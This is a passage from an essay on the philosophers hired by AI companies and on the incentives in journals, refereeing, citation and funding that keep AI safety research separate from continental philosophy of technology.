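AI companies now employ philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, and a July update added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and its models' character. One of the five at DeepMind is Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the two reviews of AI safety papers discussed earlier. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told young people that it was a great time for philosophers because the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", the University of York reported.

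The backgrounds of eight philosophers at five companies come from three sources: the Daily Nous list and the comments below it, Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today’s Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026), and an interview with Amanda Askell, W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*

| Philosopher | Company | Training or earlier posts |
|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | Anthropic | master's at Oxford, doctorate at NYU, then OpenAI |
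| Joe Carlsmith | Anthropic | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvey Lederman | Anthropic | University of Texas, and teaching at NYU |
| Iason Gabriel | Google DeepMind | political philosophy, Oxford |
| Henry Shevlin | Google DeepMind | doctorate at the City University of New York, then Cambridge |
| Geoff Keeling | Google | doctorate at Bristol |
| Lisa Miracchi Titus | Meta | doctorate at Rutgers, then NYU and a tenured post at the University of Pennsylvania |
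| Ken Archer | Microsoft | doctoral research on phenomenology and AI |

Seven of the eight came through mainstream English-speaking philosophy or an AI safety funder. On the list and in the comments, Chalmers counted about eight people with links to NYU, where he teaches. If *American Divide* is right about how leading American departments came to exclude modern European thought, companies that recruit from those departments have inherited the exclusion without having to choose it.

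Carlsmith's career shows another route, through the organisations that fund AI safety. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he joined Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) at the start of 2019. He worked on and later led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its grants, which someone there summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, where he continued to work on the same questions and largely within the same community.

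Archer is the clearest exception. His supervisor describes his dissertation as being on phenomenology and AI, and he leads work on responsible AI at Microsoft, which is closer to AI ethics than to alignment. Another is Johnny Søraker, a philosopher of technology formerly at Twente who has been at Google for some time. Ashley Shew, who mentioned him in the comments, added that other members of the Society for Philosophy and Technology move between universities and industry. Such people may be more common than the list suggests, because Daily Nous's readers are mostly philosophers, few of whom would think to mention a colleague with a doctorate in media studies.

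A continental education does not guarantee a continental outlook either. One reader proposed including Alex Karp, who heads the data company Palantir and has a doctorate from Goethe University in Frankfurt, the home of the Frankfurt School. His degree alone would not justify counting Palantir as a link to critical theory.

The available work may favour analytic training. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who consults for AI companies, described giving a model a moral dilemma, pressing it on the weak points in its argument and reporting how well it reasoned. A doctoral student about to finish a degree in AI ethics found that most company jobs require programming. The pattern predates language models. Cycorp, which tried for decades to write down common sense in predicate logic, a formal notation for stating how things are related, regularly hired philosophers. Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient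 philosophy, got a job there because he had taught logic. Analytically trained philosophers were helping to build the kind of rule-based system that Dreyfus expected to fail.

Companies also choose which philosophical ideas to use. Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* mentions Socratic questioning as a remedy for models that flatter their users, and Kant as one source for the "constitutions" that Anthropic writes to guide its models. Both traditions claim Socrates and Kant, so these examples don't show much about which tradition companies favor. Askell, the main author of the current constitution, told W Magazine that she wants a wider range of people to have a say in Claude's values, starting with the main religious groups and political perspectives in the United States and then other countries. Philosophers, lawyers, AI researchers and two Catholic priests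 had commented on the document. A company could meet that standard of breadth without consulting a phenomenologist.

The number of philosophers working for AI companies is easy to exaggerate. The Daily Nous list and its comments name roughly three dozen people, some of them occasional consultants, while APDA follows more than 6,000 recent graduates. Floridi told the Hindustan Times that philosophy departments are "haemorrhaging" staff to AI companies, but Kagan, in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, disputes such reports of a new career path.

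APDA's figures cannot settle the disagreement. The share of graduates in non-academic jobs rose from 12% to 17% between its last two reports, and technology is the second most common sector after education, but Jennings does not say how many of those jobs are in AI. She also counts anyone who has ever held a permanent academic post as still having one, so the data would not show a move like Titus's from a tenured job to Meta.

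## Professional incentives to stay within one literature

Where people work also affects who judges their work. A philosopher looking for a permanent job needs articles that a hiring committee will respect, while a safety researcher at a company may need only a preprint that colleagues read. Neither gains much professionally from citing the other's literature, which could keep the two fields apart even without hostility between them. Most of the evidence comes from philosophy, and much of it concerns analytic and continental philosophers in general.

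### Credit by venue

Philosophers earn credit by publishing in highly ranked journals, and many of the rankings are polls. In a 2022 poll of general philosophy journals on the blog Leiter Reports, *Mind* came fourth, the *Journal of Philosophy* fifth, *Philosophical Studies* seventh and *Analysis* tenth. *Philosophical Studies* published the special issue on AI safety, so an analytic philosopher who writes on alignment has a well-ranked outlet. According to PJIP's *journal directory*, the review section of *Analysis* covers continental philosophy only when a work is centrally relevant to analytic philosophy. A poll of general journals also excludes specialist journals such as *Techné*.

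Journal rankings depend partly on who votes. *Ranking philosophy journals* reports a 2022 survey of people who had recently published in 40 general journals, so it left out people who had given up on those journals. Among the 351 who replied, specialism and ties to a journal had some influence on rankings, while the other traits tested, such as age and gender, did not. Daily Nous' *New “Meta-Ranking” of Philosophy Journals* quotes the study's warning that methods and traditions are "unevenly distributed across journals".

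The top-ranked journals also contain very little about continental philosophers. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Continental/Analytic Divide Is Alive and Well in Philosophy*, searched JSTOR for mentions of leading figures, comparing *Mind*, *Noûs*, the *Philosophical Review* and the *Journal of Philosophy* with 135 other philosophy journals. Nietzsche, Heidegger, Sartre, Foucault and Derrida appeared in 48 of the 1,760 articles (2.7%) that the four journals had published since 2000. In the 2010s, 5 of the four journals' 764 articles mentioned Heidegger, whereas about 43 would have done so at the rate of the other journals (1,474 of 26,084).

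Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Ghettoization of Nietzsche*, took the share of articles in the top three journals that mention a group of philosophers and divided it by the share elsewhere. The ratio was about 1.5 for five analytic philosophers and 0.2 for five continental philosophers.

Brian Leiter offered a more innocent explanation on his blog, Leiter Reports, in *Analytic/Continental divide in the journals* (2022). He argued that only the *Philosophical Review*, of the four journals, regularly publishes papers on historical figures, and that Frege is still part of current debates in logic and language in a way that Nietzsche is not. Schwitzgebel had already addressed this objection in 2012. He ran the same searches for Descartes, Hume, Plato and Kant, and found that mentions of them had also declined in the leading journals, but not enough to explain the gap. In 2022 he also checked whether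 the four journals' lack of interest in ethics explained it. Two leading ethics journals mentioned the five continental names only 38 times in 17 years, about once per journal per year. Leiter's point probably accounts for some of the gap, but not most of it.

None of this shows that authors avoid Heidegger because of the rankings. Better evidence comes from a journal that changed its policy. In *Analytic philosophy, 1925-1969*, Katzav classified the contents of the *Journal of Philosophy* and found that papers that were neither analytic nor historical fell from about 40% in 1961 (24 papers) to about 5% in 1962 (three papers). The drop was too sudden to reflect a change in the whole profession's interests. Katzav attributes it to Robert Cumming, who became editor in 1958, accepted nothing new until he had cleared a large backlog, and then applied new standards.

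According to Arthur Danto, a later editor, Cumming's heroes were Husserl, Heidegger, Sartre and Merleau-Ponty, so dislike of continental philosophy is an unlikely motive for the first change. Papers in phenomenology and existentialism continued to appear after that change but nearly disappeared once Danto and two colleagues took over in 1964. The journal published nine such papers from 1961 to 1963 and at most two from 1964 to 1967. Some regular contributors, among them John Wild, stopped appearing there although their careers continued.

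A reader of Leiter Reports suggested how such a policy might spread. As more people compete for posts at elite departments, newcomers write about the thinkers that current faculty admire, and the same faculty edit the elite journals. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits with *Prestige Bias*, which argues that hiring in philosophy favours prestigious journals and subjects that philosophers see as "core topics". These do not usually include philosophy of technology.

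### Speed

Slow publication makes it harder to justify time spent reading an unfamiliar literature. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, calculated from a survey of journals that the average rejection rate in 2013 was 88.3%. If every submission had the same chance, an author would need an average of eight or nine attempts for each acceptance (1 ÷ 0.117). Good papers need fewer, but each attempt can take months. Cumming evidently knew that authors cared about speed, since Danto recalled that he offered prompt publication as an incentive.

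A safety researcher can post a preprint as soon as it is finished, and the Alignment Journal's founders count slow review among the faults of traditional journals. A researcher who added a section on Simondon to publish in a philosophy journal would wait a long time for credit that colleagues had already given to the preprint. Philosophers without a permanent post are also short of time. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Citations and the Ethics of Credit*, Robert Gressis pointed out that looking for lesser-known work takes time, which people facing a tenure deadline or heavy teaching may not have. These are reasons to expect an effect on what people read, but nobody quoted here compared the reading of authors who publish quickly and those who publish slowly.

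### Choice of referees

Journal editors choose whose approval an author needs, and at *Mind*, for much of the twentieth century, the editor did nearly all the judging himself. Katzav and Vaesen found that the journal changed abruptly after 1925 under G. E. Moore, one of the founders of analytic philosophy. From then until 1940 it published no full-length paper in favour of pluralistic idealism, which takes reality to be a community of minds, and only three in favour of absolute idealism, although British philosophers went on defending both elsewhere. When Gilbert Ryle attacked R. G. Collingwood in *Mind* in 1935, Collingwood replied in a private letter, saying that no editor would consider publishing his answer.

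When Ryle succeeded Moore as editor of *Mind*, he drastically cut the length of articles. J. N. Findlay thought this drove philosophers outside the dominant school to found journals or write books. This is at least one reason a citation index built on articles would miss so much of what they wrote.

Modern editors share the work with referees, but Katzav and Vaesen argue that this changes little if editors pick referees who share their philosophical commitments. They also think that the mainstream's standard of rigour includes a view about which authors a paper should cite. A commenter on Robeyns's (2019) *What to do about gender and geo/linguistic bias in academic citations?* says that he cites the standard works and whatever his likely referees will enjoy, and leaves out other things because journals count references towards the word limit. This is an anecdote, but under such a limit every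 reference to Stiegler takes space that the author could have used to answer an objection.

Many papers never reach a referee. *Philosophers' Imprint* sent only about 20% of submissions to referees and rejected the rest without comment, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers' Imprint Seeks To Fill Editorial Positions*. An author whose paper combines two fields may never learn whether it was rejected for combining them.

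### Citation habits

Meena Krishnamurthy and Jessica Wilson argued that philosophers often fail to cite work that is clearly relevant to their subject. Daily Nous' *Citation Problems in Philosophy* (2015) quotes their case at length. They describe three kinds of failure:

- crediting one philosopher with an idea that another has an equal or better claim to
- declaring that people have ignored an approach when dozens have worked on it
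- presenting as new an account that the existing literature already takes for granted

Wilson gave an example from her own work in metaphysics, a theory of how mental properties depend on physical ones. She and Krishnamurthy wanted referees to reject papers that leave out clearly relevant work.

Their complaint concerns neglected authors within philosophy, especially women and people outside elite departments. To apply it to AI safety and continental philosophy, somebody must first decide that Heidegger is relevant to a paper on reward hacking, and many philosophers would say that he is not. Leiter Reports (2019) carried a defence of a narrower rule, under which authors must cite those who explicitly, and more or less uniquely, hold or reject the views under discussion. Under that rule, a safety researcher would not have to cite Heidegger. Baron (2017), in *Featured Philosopher*, also replied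 that many very good papers leave out much of the relevant literature and are no worse for it.

The most practical objection came from Richard Yetter Chappell, who argued in the comments on Daily Nous that time spent on scholarship is time lost to developing new ideas. Wilson answered that missed literature harms the field as well as the overlooked author. But a citation mainly rewards the person cited, while the person citing has to do the reading. Scholars who carefully read an unfamiliar literature therefore gain little professionally unless someone influential notices.

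Most scholars are less calculating than that. Ingrid Robeyns suspects that people cite those they know because they have read their work and remember it when adding references. She now checks each finished draft for people she has overlooked, and she found it easy to add names to the few papers where she had tried this. It would be harder for an AI safety researcher, who would first need to have heard of Ellul or Simondon.

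### Who pays for the research

Philanthropists and AI companies pay for much of AI safety research. Philosophers mostly depend on university salaries, with research councils supporting some projects. Philanthropic grants can be startlingly large for a humanities department. The new LSE group on global priorities starts with $5.3 million from one foundation. *Philosophers' Imprint*, by contrast, had seven editors when it advertised for more, and none had any reduction in other duties. Two editors read each of the more than 500 submissions received that year, or more than 140 readings per editor.

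The Alignment Journal's founders spent about $850 a paper on their trial. At that rate, refereeing the hundred or so papers that *Philosophers' Imprint* sent out would cost about $85,000 a year, and the LSE grant would cover it for about sixty years. These figures are for single projects and do not give a total for either field. A fair comparison of totals would have to separate the share of philosophers' salaries that pays for research from the share that pays for teaching.

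The purpose of the funding probably matters more than the amount. The fellowship behind the *Philosophical Studies* issue paid philosophers to work on AI safety, and companies pay their researchers for work useful to the company. Neither offers to pay for an essay on Enframing, so researchers have less incentive to write one even if no one forbids it.

Public funding can also influence a field. An abstract on PhilArchive attributes the dominance of "value-free" philosophy of science partly to the policies of the US National Science Foundation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding strongly influences relations between AI safety and AI ethics, but leave open whether particular funders encourage confrontation. Gyevnár's work on their study was funded partly by the British research councils and Kasirzadeh's by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy.

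### A threshold model

A small model combines several of these incentives. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an author is considering one reference to the other literature. Finding, reading and explaining the work takes *c* hours. If a referee recognises it, the author gains credit worth *v* hours of work. The chance of that is *s*, the share of referees who know the other field. The reference pays only if:

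*s* × *v* > *c*, or *s* > *c* ÷ *v*

If *c* is 2 hours and *v* is 10 hours, the threshold is 20%. When 10% of referees know the other field, the reference earns an average of one hour's credit for two hours' work, so a busy author leaves it out. When 30% know it, the reference earns an average of three hours' credit.

Below the threshold, separation sustains itself. Authors leave out the other literature and the next generation learns the subject from their papers, so few future referees know the other field. Above the threshold, references spread and *s* rises. One pair of fields could therefore end up mixed and another separate, even with the same attitudes and no hostility, because they started from different levels of *s*.

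The value of *s* is unknown. About 7% of philosophers who named a tradition in the PhilPapers survey chose "continental", but this is only a rough guide to *s*, because some analytic philosophers have read Heidegger and some continental philosophers have not read Simondon. Among referees at machine learning conferences, *s* is probably very small.

The effort an outside citation takes is also open to dispute. *Citation Networks in Philosophy* (Healy 2013) calls citations "cost-free", meaning that an author may cite anyone, whereas publishing in an elite journal or getting a job at a top department depends on others. Reading still takes time, and how much depends on the field. *How People Cite Old Papers in Philosophy vs. Psychology* (Knobe 2025) reports that philosophers are supposed to read old papers carefully and explain them accurately, while psychologists quite commonly cite papers they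 have never read. If a passing citation takes 15 minutes, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Philosophy's higher standard may make outside references rarer, though each one would mean more.

Editors could change the result through their choice of referees, even if no one's opinions changed. With two referees chosen independently, the chance that at least one knows the other field is 1 − (1 − *s*)², which passes 20% once *s* reaches about 11%. If the editor picks one referee from each field, recognition is almost certain. This is the best argument for the mixed review panels that Roytburg and Miller recommend.

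The threshold would instead rise from 20% to 33% (4 ÷ 12) if every referee who did not know the other field took the reference for padding and the author lost two hours' worth of credit as a result. The model also leaves out the best reason to cite a work, that it helped with the argument. In that case the author has already done the reading, and adding the reference takes almost no extra time.

### Different questions, and reasons to stay apart

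If the other literature rarely helps researchers, incentives aren't needed to explain why they don't read it. The two sides ask different questions, and perhaps each reads what it needs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results on AI ethics give this view some support, since contact seems to occur where there is something to discuss. None of the 91 papers that engaged closely with the other field dealt with robustness against attack, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. Between a quarter and three-eighths of the engaged papers dealt with learning human preferences, compared with 10% of disengaged papers.

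Analytic and continental philosophers can ask different questions and still reason in similar ways. *The analytic-continental divide in philosophical practice* (2021) describes a search of 53,260 JSTOR texts for words that signal deductive, inductive and abductive arguments (an abductive argument infers the best explanation). All three kinds appeared in journals of both traditions, with no significant difference in frequency. Signal words are a crude guide to argument, but the result is evidence that analytic referees could assess at least some continental work.

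The view that the two literatures address different questions is also weaker for topics they both cover, such as over-reliance on AI and the reduction of all values to one scale. Researchers in each could have saved some effort by using the other's work on these topics.

Even so, bringing the literatures together might do harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that bridging the AI safety and AI ethics communities may be neither feasible nor desirable, because separate groups can pursue their own lines of inquiry without having them diluted by a forced synthesis. Staying apart can also let researchers avoid divisive arguments and focus on concrete goals. The drawback they identify is that one field may rediscover the other's concepts without citing or learning from it.

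The argument from diversity applies well to continental philosophy of technology, whose main value to AI safety may be that it does not accept AI safety's starting points. A Heideggerian who learned to write for alignment referees might give up what made the work different. But separation protects a minority only if the minority has somewhere to publish and teach. British idealists shut out of *Mind* still had *Philosophy* and, from 1950, the *Philosophical Quarterly*, whose first editor was an idealist. By Katzav's account, the *Quarterly* stopped being pluralist in 1957, after its management changed. Separation had preserved idealism for a while, but could not protect it once it was losing control of its journals.

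### Telling the explanations apart

Both explanations predict few citations, so citation counts can't distinguish between them. They make different predictions about what would happen if the incentives changed but the questions stayed the same.

| Observation | If incentives keep the fields apart | If different questions do |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints compared with published versions | referees' demands change which field an author cites | outside references stay much the same |
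| Authors before and after tenure | they cite the other field more once their jobs are safe | little change |
| An editor adds a referee from the other field | outside references increase, and authors keep using them later | authors add a few and drop them in the next paper |
| Papers on a shared topic, such as reliance on AI | the gap persists | the gap narrows |

Comparing preprints with published versions is easiest, because both are often public. It would also show directly whether referees add or cut outside references. But authors who expect a hostile referee may leave such references out of the preprint too. Comparing work from before and after tenure avoids that problem, but people who have spent ten years in one literature may have lost the habit of looking outside it.

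A foundation could test this further by paying ten continental philosophers of technology to spend a year with AI safety researchers, as the Center for AI Safety did with its philosophers. Citations would almost certainly rise during the year. If they fell back once the money ended, the fellows had probably found little they needed. If safety researchers who had taken no money kept citing the fellows, each literature contained work useful to the other all along.
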